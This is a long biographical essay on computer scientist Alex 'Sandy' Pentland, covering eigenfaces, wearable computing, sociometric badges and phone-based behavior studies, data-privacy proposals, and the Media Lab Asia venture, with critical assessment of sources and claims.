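# Alex "Sandy" Pentland: a professional biography

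## Education, early posts, computer vision and wearable computing

Alex Paul "Sandy" Pentland (born 1951) is an American computer scientist. He spent most of his career at the MIT Media Lab, where he worked on computer vision and wearable computers, and later on measuring social behavior with phones and badges. He now works on artificial intelligence and social institutions at Stanford. Most accounts draw on his own biographical notes, which differ in small details and contain some large claims. Theses, papers and news reports from the time are more reliable on who did what.

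His academic posts, in outline:

- Bachelor's degree, University of Michigan
- 1981–1986: research scientist at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, and lecturer at Stanford University
- 1982: PhD, MIT, under the vision scientist Whitman Richards
- From 1986: professor at MIT
- 1995–2000: academic head of the Media Lab
- By 1997: Toshiba Professor of Media Arts and Sciences
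- Now: "Professor Post Tenure" at MIT, and a fellow at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI

European Forum Alpbach's *Dr. Alex 'Sandy' PENTLAND*, a conference biography, dates Pentland's move to MIT to 1986. SIGGRAPH's *Alex Paul Pentland*, written for a computer graphics conference in 1996, dates it to 1987 and describes his Stanford post as an industrial lectureship in computer science from 1983. Boston Global Forum's *Alex Pentland Special Profile* lists psychology as another subject he taught at Stanford.

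Sources also differ on the subject of his doctorate. He wrote his thesis, *The visual inference of shape* (1982), in MIT's Department of Psychology, but an older version of MIT Media Lab's *Alex 'Sandy' Pentland* lists the degree as "computer science, psychology, and AI", and Fudan University's *Alex Pentland* lists it as AI and psychology. Both descriptions fit the thesis topic, which was how to compute shape from local features of an image.

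His present title comes from the current version of MIT Media Lab's *Alex 'Sandy' Pentland*, which also says he "helped create and direct" the laboratory. The word "direct" needs some care, because Nicholas Negroponte was the laboratory's director in 1997, in the middle of Pentland's time as academic head, according to MIT News' *'Wearables' combine fashion, high-tech*.

### Mountains, trees and clouds

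At SRI, Pentland worked on machine vision for rough surfaces. Programs of the early 1980s could estimate an object's three-dimensional shape from how brightness changes across it, or from how a texture shrinks and tilts with distance. Pentland (1986) pointed out in *Shading Into Texture* that these methods applied only to smooth surfaces. Real surfaces are often rough and crumpled. A mountainside, for example, has no smooth surface to fit and too many bumps to list.

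Fractals offered a solution. A fractal is a shape whose roughness looks statistically the same at any magnification, and a few numbers can describe it. The main one is the fractal dimension, which for a surface runs from 2 (a smooth sheet) toward 3 (a sheet so crumpled that it nearly fills the space around it). Graphics programmers already used fractals to draw convincing mountains. In *Fractal-Based Description Of Natural Scenes*, Pentland (1984) used them to work backward from a picture to the surface it showed.

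Pentland argued that many physical processes produce fractal surfaces, and that a survey of natural images supported his model of how such surfaces appear in images, which accurately described both shaded and textured regions. The description also remains stable under changes in scale and linear changes in brightness, so a program can use it without knowing the distance to the surface. Pentland applied it to dividing an image into regions by texture, estimating shape, and distinguishing surfaces that people see as smooth from those they see as textured. The model covered both shading and texture, which earlier methods had treated separately. There was less evidence that it could be used to recover a whole landscape. In the earlier conference version, *Fractal-Based Description* (1983), Pentland demonstrated the computation on an image of a mountain.

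### Eigenfaces

Pentland did his best-known work in vision at the Media Lab with Matthew Turk. Most face recognition programs of the time located the eyes, nose and mouth and compared the distances between them. In *Face Recognition Using Eigenfaces*, Turk and Pentland (1991) objected that such programs were fragile and hard to extend to new viewpoints, and that their designers had assumed which measurements matter. They used a set of example photographs to determine which measurements to use.

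Turk and Pentland openly built on the work of Lawrence Sirovich and Michael Kirby, who had argued in 1987 that a small set of standard pictures, mixed in different proportions, can approximately reproduce every face in a collection. Each face can then be stored as a short list of proportions, or weights. Turk and Pentland extended the idea to recognition, reasoning that if these weights are enough to redraw a face, they may be enough to identify it.

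The method first treats a photograph as a list of brightness values. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 of them, so it is one point in a space of 65,536 dimensions. Faces resemble each other far more than they resemble arbitrary pictures, so their points lie in a small part of that space. The method then looks for the few directions in which the faces differ most.

Suppose there are 16 training photographs, x₁ to x₁₆. Their average is a blurred, generic face, m. Subtracting it from each photograph leaves only the ways in which that face departs from the average:

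aᵢ = xᵢ − m

These differences become the columns of a matrix A, with 65,536 rows and 16 columns. The directions of greatest variation are the eigenvectors of AAᵀ. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch, which here measures how much the faces vary in that direction. Unfortunately, AAᵀ is 65,536 by 65,536, with more than four billion entries.

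The shortcut is to reverse the order of multiplication. AᵀA is only 16 by 16. If v is an eigenvector of this small matrix, with eigenvalue λ, then

AᵀAv = λv

and multiplying both sides by A gives

AAᵀ(Av) = λ(Av)

So Av is an eigenvector of the large matrix, and it can be computed without constructing that matrix. This method loses no information, because 16 photographs can differ from their average in at most 15 independent directions.

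Each eigenvector found this way contains as many numbers as a photograph has pixels, so one can display it as a picture. The picture looks like a ghostly face, which is why the eigenvector is called an "eigenface". Turk and Pentland ranked the eigenfaces by eigenvalue and kept the top seven in many of their tests.

To recognize someone, the program subtracts the average face from the new photograph x and measures how much of each eigenface uₖ the remainder contains:

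wₖ = uₖᵀ(x − m), for k = 1 to 7

The face is now represented by seven numbers, W. The program computes the straight-line distance, ‖W − Wⱼ‖, between these and the stored numbers Wⱼ for each known person j. It picks the nearest person if that distance is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise labels the face "unknown".

The program also measures the distance between the original picture and a version rebuilt from its seven weights. Faces survive the rebuilding fairly well, but other images come out looking quite different. The program can therefore reject an object that isn't a face, even if its seven weights happen to be close to those of a known person. Applying the same check at every position in a larger scene also locates the faces.

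For the main experiment, Turk and Pentland took 432 photographs, showing 16 people in every combination of three head orientations, three sizes and three lighting conditions. They reported more than 2,500 images, apparently counting each photograph at six resolutions. They trained the program on one image per person, all taken under the same conditions, and had it identify the person in every image in the database, with no option to answer "unknown". It was right about 96% of the time when lighting changed, 85% when head orientation changed and 64% when size changed.

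The result for size was weak because the method compares pictures pixel by pixel, and when a face is enlarged, the same pixel no longer falls on the same feature. When Turk and Pentland tightened the threshold until the program made no errors, it left 19% of faces unidentified under changed lighting, 39% under changed orientation and 60% under changed size. These were good results for 1991, on a small group in controlled conditions.

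The figure for lighting turned out to be the most fragile. Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman explained why in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces* (1997). Eigenfaces capture whatever varies most across a set of photographs, and a change in lighting can alter a picture more than a change of person, so the top eigenfaces may describe the lighting. Their alternative, Fisherfaces, uses directions along which photographs of different people differ a lot while photographs of the same person differ little.

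They trained both methods on images of five people lit from nearly straight ahead, then moved the light. With the light 30 degrees off the camera's axis, the eigenface method, using ten eigenfaces, misidentified only 4.4% of images. At 45 degrees it misidentified 41.5%, compared with 4.6% for Fisherfaces. Discarding the three largest eigenfaces, which tend to capture differences in lighting, reduced the 41.5% error rate only to 27.7%.

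Turk and Pentland did not report the angles of their lights, so their 96% accuracy may be consistent with these findings if the lighting changes were mild. Fisherfaces also require several labeled photographs of each person, whereas Turk and Pentland had used one. Belhumeur and colleagues left open how well their method would work with large databases or with people seen under only one kind of light.

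Pentland's group kept improving its system, adding automatic alignment and statistical matching. In September 1996 it entered the final round of FERET, a face recognition competition run by the US Army Research Laboratory. The round used nearly 3,800 frontal images. The group reported on the MIT Media Lab's *Face Recognition Demo Page* that it came first, typically 10% ahead of the next best entrant. Deep neural networks, which learn their own features from very large collections of labeled faces, have since replaced eigenfaces in practical face recognition.

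### From smart rooms to wearable computers

Besides classifying stored photographs, Turk and Pentland's system monitored a room through a fixed camera. It detected whatever moved and applied a few simple rules, such as that a small blob above a larger one is probably a head. It then tried to recognize the face two or three times a second. Turk and Pentland intended the system for offices and households.

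This was an early part of what became known as a smart room, whose sensors let a computer follow and respond to the people in it. By 1996 Trevor Darrell, Baback Moghaddam and Pentland had written a paper on tracking faces and estimating head pose in an "interactive room". Pentland then headed the laboratory's Perceptual Computing Section, which, according to SIGGRAPH, had more than fifty researchers in vision, graphics, speech, music and human-machine interaction.

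A smart room can only help people while they are inside it. Wearable computing instead puts the computer and camera on the person's body, where the computer stays on and responds to the wearer's situation. In *Augmented Reality Through Wearable Computing*, Starner, Mann and colleagues (1997) described a community of Media Lab users who wore networked computers over long periods to find out what they were useful for. Pentland was the last of the eight authors.

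The standard kit was a Private Eye display worn in front of one eye, a one-handed keyboard called the Twiddler, a 50-megahertz 486 processor, 16 megabytes of memory and about a gigabyte of disk. Members of the community customized it. A radio link sent camera video that the processor could not handle to a workstation and returned the results. The community also considered who would hold the data. Infrared beacons in the ceiling let the wearer's computer determine its location, which it shared only if the wearer chose to.

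The Remembrance Agent, by Bradley Rhodes and Thad Starner, is the clearest example of what they wanted such a machine to do. It ran inside a text editor and monitored what the user typed and read. It used the last 10, 50 or 500 words to search the user's own email and notes for documents with similar vocabulary. The best matches appeared as single lines at the bottom of the screen, each with a relevance score, and the user could ignore them or open one with a keystroke. Searching personal files avoided the trouble a general search engine has with ambiguous words. A chemist who typed "agents" would get documents about solvents, while an AI researcher would get documents about software. Starner and colleagues explained why this should help memory but gave no measurements of whether it did.

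The wearable also used eigenfaces. It could compare a face with a database of 8,000 in about a second and show the person's name and other details in the display. Aligning the face first was the slow step and could take about a minute on a faster machine, so the wearer helped by centering the other person's head on a mark in the display.

A better-tested project was a program that recognized American Sign Language. *Real-Time American Sign Language Recognition Using Desk and Wearable Computer Based Video* (Starner, Weaver and Pentland, 1998) describes the system, which used one color camera and no gloves. The program found the hands by skin color and treated each as a blob, measuring its position, movement, size, angle and elongation without tracking fingers. It fed these measurements to a hidden Markov model, a statistical method borrowed from speech recognition that represents each sign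 as a series of unseen stages and finds the sequence of signs that best explains the video.

The vocabulary was 40 of the language's roughly 6,000 common signs, and every sentence had the same form: pronoun, verb, noun, adjective, and the first pronoun again. The program recognized 92% of words correctly in new sentences with a camera on a desk, and 98% with the camera in a cap, pointing down at the signer's hands.

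| Test on new sentences | Desk camera | Cap camera |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pattern known to the program | 91.9% | 97.8% |
| Any number of words in any order | 74.5% | 96.8% |

The experiment can't establish that the wearer's own viewpoint is better, because a different person signed for each camera and the recording methods had improved by the time of the cap test. One hand hiding the other was also less of a problem for the cap camera. Because each system had only one signer, the results don't show that either would work for a stranger. The program also ignored finger spelling and facial expression, which carries grammar in sign language. Starner, Weaver and Pentland acknowledged most of these limits and called for a controlled comparison.

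On October 15, 1997, the Media Lab held a symposium on wearables for 1,400 people, followed by a fashion show called "Beauty and the Bits". The show had about 40 outfits by the lab's researchers and students from design schools in New York, Milan, Paris and Tokyo. The organizers acknowledged in MIT Media Lab's *Beauty and the Bits* that some garments contained working technology and others were fanciful. A denim jacket had a working musical keyboard embroidered on it, while a jester's hat, imagined for the year 2017, would turn sign language into speech.

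Pentland's work toward the show began in 1995, when he started a collaboration with Creapole, the Paris school, that led to an earlier show there. At the 1997 symposium he gave a talk on the history of wearables, and he encouraged his students to speak to reporters directly. He helped run the event, but The Spokesman-Review named another Media Lab professor, Michael Hawley, as the symposium's organizer.

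### Who deserves the credit

Journalists and biographers have credited Pentland with more than this record supports. He is sometimes called a "father of wearables", and in a 2012 headline Forbes called him the "Grandfather of Google Glass", the computer in a spectacle frame that Google unveiled that year. His MIT profile lists "wearable computing (Google Glass)" among the fields that he and his students "pioneered".

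Wearable computers predate Pentland's work on them. The history that Rhodes compiled, reproduced in UC Irvine Libraries' *A BRIEF HISTORY OF WEARABLE COMPUTING*, lists the first as a device for beating roulette, which Ed Thorp and Claude Shannon disclosed in 1966. Steve Mann was carrying a computer in a backpack, with a display in his glasses, in the early 1980s, before Pentland joined the MIT faculty. Doug Platt built a hip-mounted machine around the Private Eye in 1991.

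Starner and Platt designed the Lizzy, the first general-purpose wearable at MIT, in 1992 or 1993, according to *Real Life Examples and Research*, an MIT Media Lab presentation with Pentland's name on it. Mann developed the wireless video system and the idea of "mediated reality", in which a computer alters everything the wearer sees. Rhodes developed the Remembrance Agent.

The connection to Google Glass is mainly through Starner, who had been wearing a computer since 1993. He had shown a clunky version to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about a decade before his 2013 interview with MIT Technology Review, *Wearable Computing Pioneer Says Google Glass Offers "Killer Existence"*. In 2010 he wrote to them again. He recalled in WABE's *Ga. Tech Professor Linked to Google Glass* that they had decided to start the project a month earlier and soon made him its technical lead. Others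 from the MIT group also worked on Glass. Georgia Tech's *The MIT Roots of Google Glass* (2012) relays a Boston Globe column about several former students on the project.

Pentland supervised Starner's 1995 master's thesis on sign language, co-wrote the main papers, led the section in which much of the work took place, and supplied the face recognition method that the wearables used. He also did a lot to draw attention to the field. "Pioneered with his students" is a fair description of his role, but the parenthesis about Google Glass is not, because Google started the project and Starner led its technical work.

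## The Human Dynamics group and Connection Science: measuring social behavior

The wearable computers of the 1990s used sensors to help the person wearing them. Pentland then put sensors on everyone in a group to study the group itself. Social scientists usually studied groups with surveys, which rely on people to remember whom they talked to and for how long. His Media Lab group, Human Dynamics, used badges and phones to get a continuous record instead.

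### What the badges and phones recorded

A sociometric badge hangs from the neck like an ordinary office badge. Waber (2011) described how it works in *Understanding the Link Between Changes in Social Support and Changes in Outcomes*, an MIT thesis that Pentland supervised. Every two seconds the badge sends an infrared signal that another badge can receive only within about a meter and inside a 30-degree cone, so a detection suggests that two people are facing each other. A Bluetooth radio picks up other badges within about ten meters in any direction, and an accelerometer measures how much the wearer moves. Software uses the pitch and volume of the voice to determine who is speaking and when, without analyzing the words.

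Tanzeem Choudhury and Pentland had found in earlier tests that infrared sensors of this kind caught about 87% of face-to-face interactions. The sensors miss people who talk side by side. Waber had hoped to use Bluetooth to pick out groups in conversation, but its range was too long to separate them from other people nearby.

People already carried phones, so measuring behavior with them required no special hardware. For *Reality Mining*, Eagle and Pentland (2005) gave Nokia smartphones to 100 people at MIT for an academic year. Seventy-five were students or faculty at the Media Lab, and 25 were new students at the business school next door. The phones logged calls, nearby Bluetooth devices, cell towers, the applications in use and whether the phone was charging. They did not record the content of calls or messages.

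Each phone scanned for Bluetooth devices only once every five minutes, because constant scanning drained an older battery in about 18 hours. The scans could miss short meetings or register a stranger on the other side of a wall. Some people switched their phones off at night or in class. Even so, a statistical model trained on a month of data from several users could usually classify a person as at home, at the office or elsewhere with more than 95% accuracy.

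Friendship was harder to detect, because colleagues who dislike each other may still spend all day in the same room. In *Mobile Phone Data for Inferring Social Network Structure* (2008), Eagle, Pentland and Lazer compared 330,000 hours of data from 94 of the participants with their own reports of their relationships. Friends tended to be near each other away from work, in the evenings and on weekends. The researchers used such patterns to correctly identify 95% of the pairs in which each person had named the other as a friend.

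That figure leaves out one-sided friendships, which are harder to classify, and it comes from a single university where people kept similar schedules. Being near someone is also only a rough indicator of knowing them. Sekara and Lehmann (2014), in *The Strength of Friendship Ties in Proximity Sensor Data*, found that pairs whose phones detected only a weak Bluetooth signal from each other were less likely to meet again or to be friends online. A study that counts every Bluetooth contact equally will therefore include many that are weak evidence of a social tie.

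### Smart groups and productive teams

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and attribute this to a general factor in intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris et al., 2010), Pentland and his four co-authors asked whether the same is true of groups.

They ran two studies with 699 people in total. In one, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation, and then played checkers against a computer. In the other, 152 groups of two to five people did similar tasks and finished with an architectural design problem. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single factor, which the researchers called c, explained 43% of the variation in scores in the first study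 and 44% in the second. It also predicted how well groups did on the final task, while the members' average intelligence did not.

Across both studies, c correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15). It correlated somewhat more strongly with their skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26) and with the proportion of women (0.23), the latter largely because the women scored better on the eyes test. The strongest correlation was among the groups that wore the badges, where c was lower when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41).

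Other researchers disputed both the factor and its causes. In *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people in three studies and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from turn-taking or from having more women in a group. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed existing data the same year and argued that a general factor explains little of how groups perform on most tasks.

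Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues answered with *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), which pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a single factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill. Given that much data, some general factor probably exists, but how independent it is of IQ is less clear. The turn-taking result needs the most caution because it rested on a subset of the groups and Bates and Gupta failed to reproduce it.

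Pentland made much stronger claims about teams at work. His best-known example is a call center at a bank, which Piore identifies in *Designing a Happier Workplace* as Bank of America. Four teams of about 20 people wore badges for six weeks. The bank staggered the 15-minute breaks within each team, so teammates had few chances to talk to each other.

Waber found that employees finished calls faster if the people they talked to also talked to one another. Across 68 employees, the correlation between having such a close-knit network and average call length was −0.61. That is strong, but it doesn't show which came first. People who are good at the job may find it easier to make friends there.

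So the researchers ran an experiment in which the bank gave two of the four teams a shared break. Three months later, everyone wore the badges again, and the employees' networks had become more close-knit. But when Waber submitted his thesis, the bank had not released any productivity data for this second phase. Managers told him they were confident of an improvement, and they forecast a gain of $15 million a year from changing breaks throughout their call centers. Waber wrote that he could not validate the estimate.

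The missing results appeared a year later in Harvard Business Review, where Pentland (2012) reported in *The New Science of Building Great Teams* that calls had become 8% shorter on average across the call center and more than 20% shorter in the lower-performing teams. He repeated the $15 million forecast without Waber's caveat and gave no separate figures for the teams that had kept their old breaks. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether calls were getting shorter everywhere for other reasons. The weakest teams would also probably have improved somewhat anyway, because an unusually bad period is partly bad luck.

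Pentland argued in the article that, in general, patterns of communication matter as much to a team's success as intelligence, personality, skill and the content of discussions combined. He based this on badge data from about 2,500 people in 21 organizations. He measured a team's "energy" (how much its members communicate), "engagement" (how evenly they take part) and "exploration" (how much they talk to other teams). Energy and engagement outside meetings explained a third of the differences in productivity between the call center's teams. If those were the four teams in Waber's thesis, this finding rests on very little evidence.

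The advice was often cheap to try. One software company held beer parties to get its employees talking, but the badge data showed little or no effect. Longer lunch tables, where strangers had to sit together, made a large difference. Pentland also had a commercial interest in the subject. He chaired Sociometric Solutions, later renamed Humanyze, and his co-researchers on the call center study worked there.

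### Ten red balloons

On December 5, 2009, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, placed ten red weather balloons around the continental United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to report all ten locations. A team from Pentland's group won in 8 hours and 52 minutes, although it had launched its website only two days before.

The team needed thousands of strangers to look for balloons and to recruit their friends, even though those friends might then compete with them for the money. It set aside $4,000 per balloon. The finder would get $2,000, the person who had invited the finder $1,000, the person who had invited that person $500, and so on.

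Suppose that Ann signs up on the website and invites Ben, Ben invites Carla, and Carla finds a balloon. In a chain of r people, the person in position k receives

4,000 / 2^(r − k + 1) dollars

Here r is 3. Carla, in position 3, gets 4,000/2 = $2,000, Ben gets 4,000/4 = $1,000 and Ann gets 4,000/8 = $500. The total is $3,500, which leaves $500 unspent. A longer chain uses more of the money but never all of it, since the total is 4,000 × (1 − 1/2^r).

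Carla gets $2,000 however long the chain is, so she has no reason to sign up separately and cut Ben out. But a finder could cheat by inventing extra recruits, as Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, an early version of the team's paper. If Carla "invites" a made-up person who then reports the balloon, she collects $3,000 under her two names, and Ben's share falls to $500. The team found no successful cases of this in its data, perhaps because the contest ended so quickly.

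*Time-Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, 2011), the version that Pickard published with Pentland and five others, reported that the team had recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours. The largest chain of invitations reached 602 people, and the longest had 14 steps. But on average each person recruited fewer than one other, even leaving out those who joined alone and recruited nobody. At that rate a chain eventually dies out, so the team also needed people to keep coming to the website on their own.

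The payment rule probably helped, but one contest can't show how much. A Georgia Tech team with about 1,400 active members found nine balloons after promising its winnings to the Red Cross. It had started earlier and had more time to attract press coverage. MIT's name may also have drawn people in.

Pentland and his co-authors later warned, in *Limits of Social Mobilization* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2013), that people may expect too much of such methods because they hear mainly about the successes. False reports were another problem. The MIT team had weeded them out by hand, inspecting photographs and checking whether a sender's internet address matched the claimed location. According to *Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020), saboteurs disrupted several later contests, including a 2011 DARPA challenge to piece together shredded documents.

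### Two books and their critics

Pentland presented this research to general readers in two books. *Honest Signals* (2008) argues that people constantly communicate through behavior they barely control, such as how energetically and steadily they speak, how much they copy each other's gestures and who sets the rhythm of the conversation. The signals are "honest" because they are hard to fake. In the Harvard Business Review article, he suggested that these signals are older than language and still shape how people make decisions together.

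His evidence was that such signals predict results. For example, his group used data from badges worn at a cocktail reception to predict which teams would win a business plan contest. This doesn't show that the content of the plans was unimportant, since people with a good plan may talk about it with more energy.

*Social Physics* (2014) extends the argument from conversations to cities and societies. Pentland holds that people learn most of their habits and opinions from those around them, so the flow of ideas largely determines how productive and creative a community is. He argues that with enough data from phones and credit cards, researchers could describe this flow mathematically, and governments and companies could improve it with incentives aimed at relationships. In one of his group's experiments, paying people when their friends exercised raised activity more per dollar than paying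 them for their own exercise. The balloon contest used the same kind of incentive.

A review of Pentland's *Social Physics* in Stanford Social Innovation Review said the later chapters left it unclear whether social physics was a science or an ideology. The technology writer Nicholas Carr was harsher in *The Limits of Social Engineering*, published in MIT Technology Review. In a passage that beSpacific reproduced, he argued that even if Pentland could solve the privacy problem, a model that treats social life as stimulus and response "ignores the deep, structural sources of social ills". People do copy their peers, but money, history and prejudice help determine who those peers are. If planners take the existing pattern of influence as given, they will make it run more smoothly and leave its injustices in place.

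In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, treated Pentland as a leading theorist of what she opposes. She compared him to the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to design a better society by controlling the rewards people receive. She argues that companies that can observe everyone and adjust their surroundings gain a new kind of power, which she calls "instrumentarian", and don't need to threaten or persuade people. In her view, decisions that citizens ought to debate then become technical problems for whoever owns the sensors.

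Pentland hoped for more democratic uses, and the people in his studies had agreed to take part, but his own article shows why workers might worry. A bank in Prague displayed its teams' communication maps for all of them to see. Pentland wrote that leaders could use such maps to assess "invisible" members and to ask whether they were the right people for the project. Although the badges didn't record what people said, a shy employee might reasonably object to being assessed this way.

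### The New Deal on Data

Pentland had begun to answer the privacy objection before either critic wrote. In a chapter for the World Economic Forum's *Global Information Technology Report* in 2009, he proposed a New Deal on Data, modeled on common-law rights of ownership. People would have the right to possess data about themselves, to control how others use it, and to destroy it or pass it on. He thought these rights would protect people and also make more data available for medicine, transport and research, because people share more readily when they can change their minds.

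To put this into practice, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, Pentland and two colleagues designed openPDS, a personal data store described in *openPDS* (2014). Normally an app copies a user's raw data to the app owner's servers. With openPDS, the data stay in a store that the user controls. The app sends a question to the store, where a program computes the answer and sends back only that. For example, the store could send a music app the information that its user is running without sending any location records. In 2005, Eagle and Pentland had similarly hoped that future phones would analyze private data without sending them anywhere.

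The next year de Montjoye, Pentland and two others showed why removing names isn't enough to make data anonymous. For *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (2015), they studied three months of credit card records, without names or card numbers, from 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. Four purchases, each identified only by shop and day, were enough to single out 90% of the people. Knowing the approximate prices raised the risk of being identified by 22% on average.

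So someone who had seen a colleague buy coffee or lunch on four days could probably find that colleague's row in the data and read every other purchase. David Sánchez and two colleagues objected in 2016 that established anonymization methods, properly applied, would have protected the data. They had a point, but those methods blur or remove details, which makes the data less useful for research. The original study was good evidence that companies shouldn't release detailed records and call them anonymous.

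The New Deal is a reasonable answer to worries about leaks and data being transferred without permission, but a much weaker one to Carr and Zuboff. An employee who owns the data from a badge may still feel unable to refuse when the boss asks for it. An advertiser can influence someone with answers from a data store just as it could with the raw data, and may need only one answer. Carr's objection would stand even if everyone gave free and informed consent, because it concerns what planners do with the results.

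### Davos and the GDPR

According to his MIT Media Lab profile, Pentland co-led the World Economic Forum discussion in Davos "that led to" the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The profile gives no evidence for this claim.

The Forum is a private foundation known for its annual meeting of executives, politicians and academics in Davos, Switzerland. It has no part in making EU law. It published Pentland's 2009 chapter and in 2010 started a project called Rethinking Personal Data, whose first major report described personal data as a new "asset class".

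The law has older roots in the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which already gave people rights to see and correct data about them. In 2009 the European Commission began a public consultation on replacing the directive, because technology had changed and member states applied it differently. The Lisbon Treaty, which took effect that December, gave the EU a clearer legal basis for a new law. The Commission set out its approach in November 2010 and proposed the regulation in January 2012. The European Parliament and national governments negotiated until the end of 2015 and adopted the regulation in 2016. It took effect in May 2018.

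The GDPR partly overlaps with Pentland's ideas. It lets people obtain their data and take them to another company, as he wanted, but it follows European legal tradition in treating data protection as a fundamental right rather than as something like ownership. EU officials go to Davos, and some may well have heard Pentland's proposals there and found them useful. The record supports the claim that he was an early and prominent voice in an international debate while the EU was rewriting its law, but not the claim that his proposals led to the GDPR.

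### MIT Connection Science

Pentland also founded MIT Connection Science, a program that brings together researchers from across the university to study how people, organizations and machines influence each other through networks. It aims to understand society using large data sets and to build systems that let people share data safely.

For its second aim, the program helped develop Open Algorithms (OPAL), which applies the principle of openPDS to whole institutions. A phone company keeps its records on its own servers, researchers send in approved programs, and only aggregate results leave the servers. The partners chose Senegal and Colombia for pilots. Pentland and his colleagues set out their ideas about such systems in *Trusted Data* and *Building the New Economy*, both from MIT Press.

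The program's research is hard to separate from Pentland's other work because the same people often belonged to several groups at MIT. Much of it uses phone location data to study cities, with far more phones than the 100 Nokias. In a 2021 study of 4.5 million phone users in 11 American cities, Pentland, Esteban Moro and others found that places close together, sometimes very close, can differ greatly in how much they mix people of different incomes. People who visited places frequented by other income groups experienced less segregation, and home address alone was a poor guide to how much segregation a person experienced.

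A 2023 study of more than a million users in four cities found that the income diversity of people's encounters fell by 15% to 30% during the COVID-19 pandemic. The drop lasted into late 2021, after overall movement had recovered, partly because people had become less willing to explore new places.

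## Media Lab Asia, companies, advisory roles and honors

In 2000, Pentland helped interest the Indian government in a research laboratory modeled on the MIT Media Lab. The laboratory was his most ambitious attempt to take the Media Lab's methods outside the university, but MIT left it within two years. He also pursued this goal through companies, a program for student entrepreneurs and seats on advisory boards.

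### Media Lab Asia

Pramod Mahajan, India's information technology minister, visited the Media Lab in June 2000. The lab and a presentation by Pentland greatly impressed him, according to *The end of a partnership* (2003), a detailed account in the Indian newsmagazine Frontline. Supporters of the idea also argued that China or Singapore would take the opportunity if India didn't.

Officials and scientists were more cautious. A committee under the computer scientist V. Rajaraman asked what MIT would contribute and doubted that private companies would pay for long-term research. In February 2001, a joint MIT-government task force warned that the Media Lab had never run field projects on this scale. The Cabinet still approved the plan that May.

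The Indian government committed 650 million rupees (about $14 million) to Media Lab Asia for a trial year, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Media Lab Asia Project Cleared by Cabinet* (2001). The ten-year budget was 51 billion rupees (roughly $1.1 billion), and industry and other sponsors were supposed to provide more than 80% of it. MIT would get $1.7 million for its part in the first year, according to MIT News' *MIT, Indian government establishing Media Laboratory Asia joint project*.

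Pentland's biographies plausibly describe him as a co-founder and co-director of Media Lab Asia, but he shared the work with several others from MIT. Negroponte led the negotiations in Delhi and became vice-chairman under Mahajan. Neil Gershenfeld coordinated the technology, and Michael Best was one of the directors, according to Physics Today's *MIT Media Lab Spawns International Offshoots* (2002).

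The research took place at five of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's leading engineering schools. Gershenfeld argued that many of the hardest problems in development need the most advanced technology rather than the simplest. Residents of one village wanted computers to replace their handwritten land records, which were a source of corruption. The computers would have to be cheap, run on human power, work in several languages, serve people who can't read, and keep the records secure. Other researchers worked on a printer that would let women who embroider for a living download patterns and iron them onto cloth.

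The project closest to Pentland was DakNet, a rural data network that he described with Richard Fletcher and Amir Hasson in 2004. *Dak* is Hindi for "post", and vehicles carried the network's data like mail. A villager wrote an email or filled in a form at a kiosk, where a computer stored it. When a bus or motorcycle with a small Wi-Fi radio and memory passed, the kiosk sent it the outgoing messages and received any replies. When the vehicle reached a town with an Internet connection, it sent the messages on and collected new replies.

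A village on the route therefore needed no phone line, tower or satellite dish. People had to wait hours for an answer, which ruled out phone calls and ordinary web browsing but was good enough for email and official forms. The team tried the system on a bus in the Indian state of Karnataka, where villagers used it to request land records, and on motorcycles that served rural schools in Cambodia. These trials showed that the technology worked but gave much less evidence about whether villagers would pay for it. As mobile phone networks spread, there was also less reason to wait hours for an answer.

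### Why MIT left

Little of the expected private money came. Frontline found only one corporate contribution, 15 million rupees from Tata Consultancy Services. By October 2002 Media Lab Asia had spent 229 million rupees, of which about 42% went to MIT and 34% to the IITs and work in the field.

MIT's share of the spending looks large because its fee was fixed at about 15% of the first-year budget, and the project had spent only about a third of that budget. The Indian researchers still had reason to be annoyed, because each institute had hoped for about 100 million rupees and even Kanpur, which received the most, had got only 16 million.

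An evaluation committee nevertheless recommended a ten-year extension in December 2002. Arun Shourie, who had replaced Mahajan as minister, then asked the researchers what MIT had contributed. Ashok Jhunjhunwala, who coordinated the work in Chennai, told Frontline that MIT had contributed nothing technical. Krithi Ramamritham, his counterpart in Mumbai, thought the project was well conceived, but recalled that the MIT visitors mostly gave talks and commented on work already under way, and that nobody had settled what MIT was supposed to provide. MIT also wanted a further fee for use of the Media Lab name, which Frontline put at "$5 million or $1 million a year over 10 years", but Shourie refused.

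In May 2003 Negroponte announced that he and Pentland had met the minister and decided to leave. He accused Shourie of not believing in rural development through technology and of wanting "step-by-step deliverables", according to *MIT pulls out of Media Lab Asia citing differences with Shourie* (2003) by Dharam Shourie, a reporter who shares the minister's surname. The minister told Rediff (2003) that the agreement had already lapsed on March 31 and that he had not renewed it because the researchers couldn't identify MIT's contribution. *Media Lab Leaves Asian Offshoot* (Feder, 2003) reported a complaint from Walter Bender, the Media Lab's executive director, that the minister had dismissed staff, including the chief executive, without MIT's agreement.

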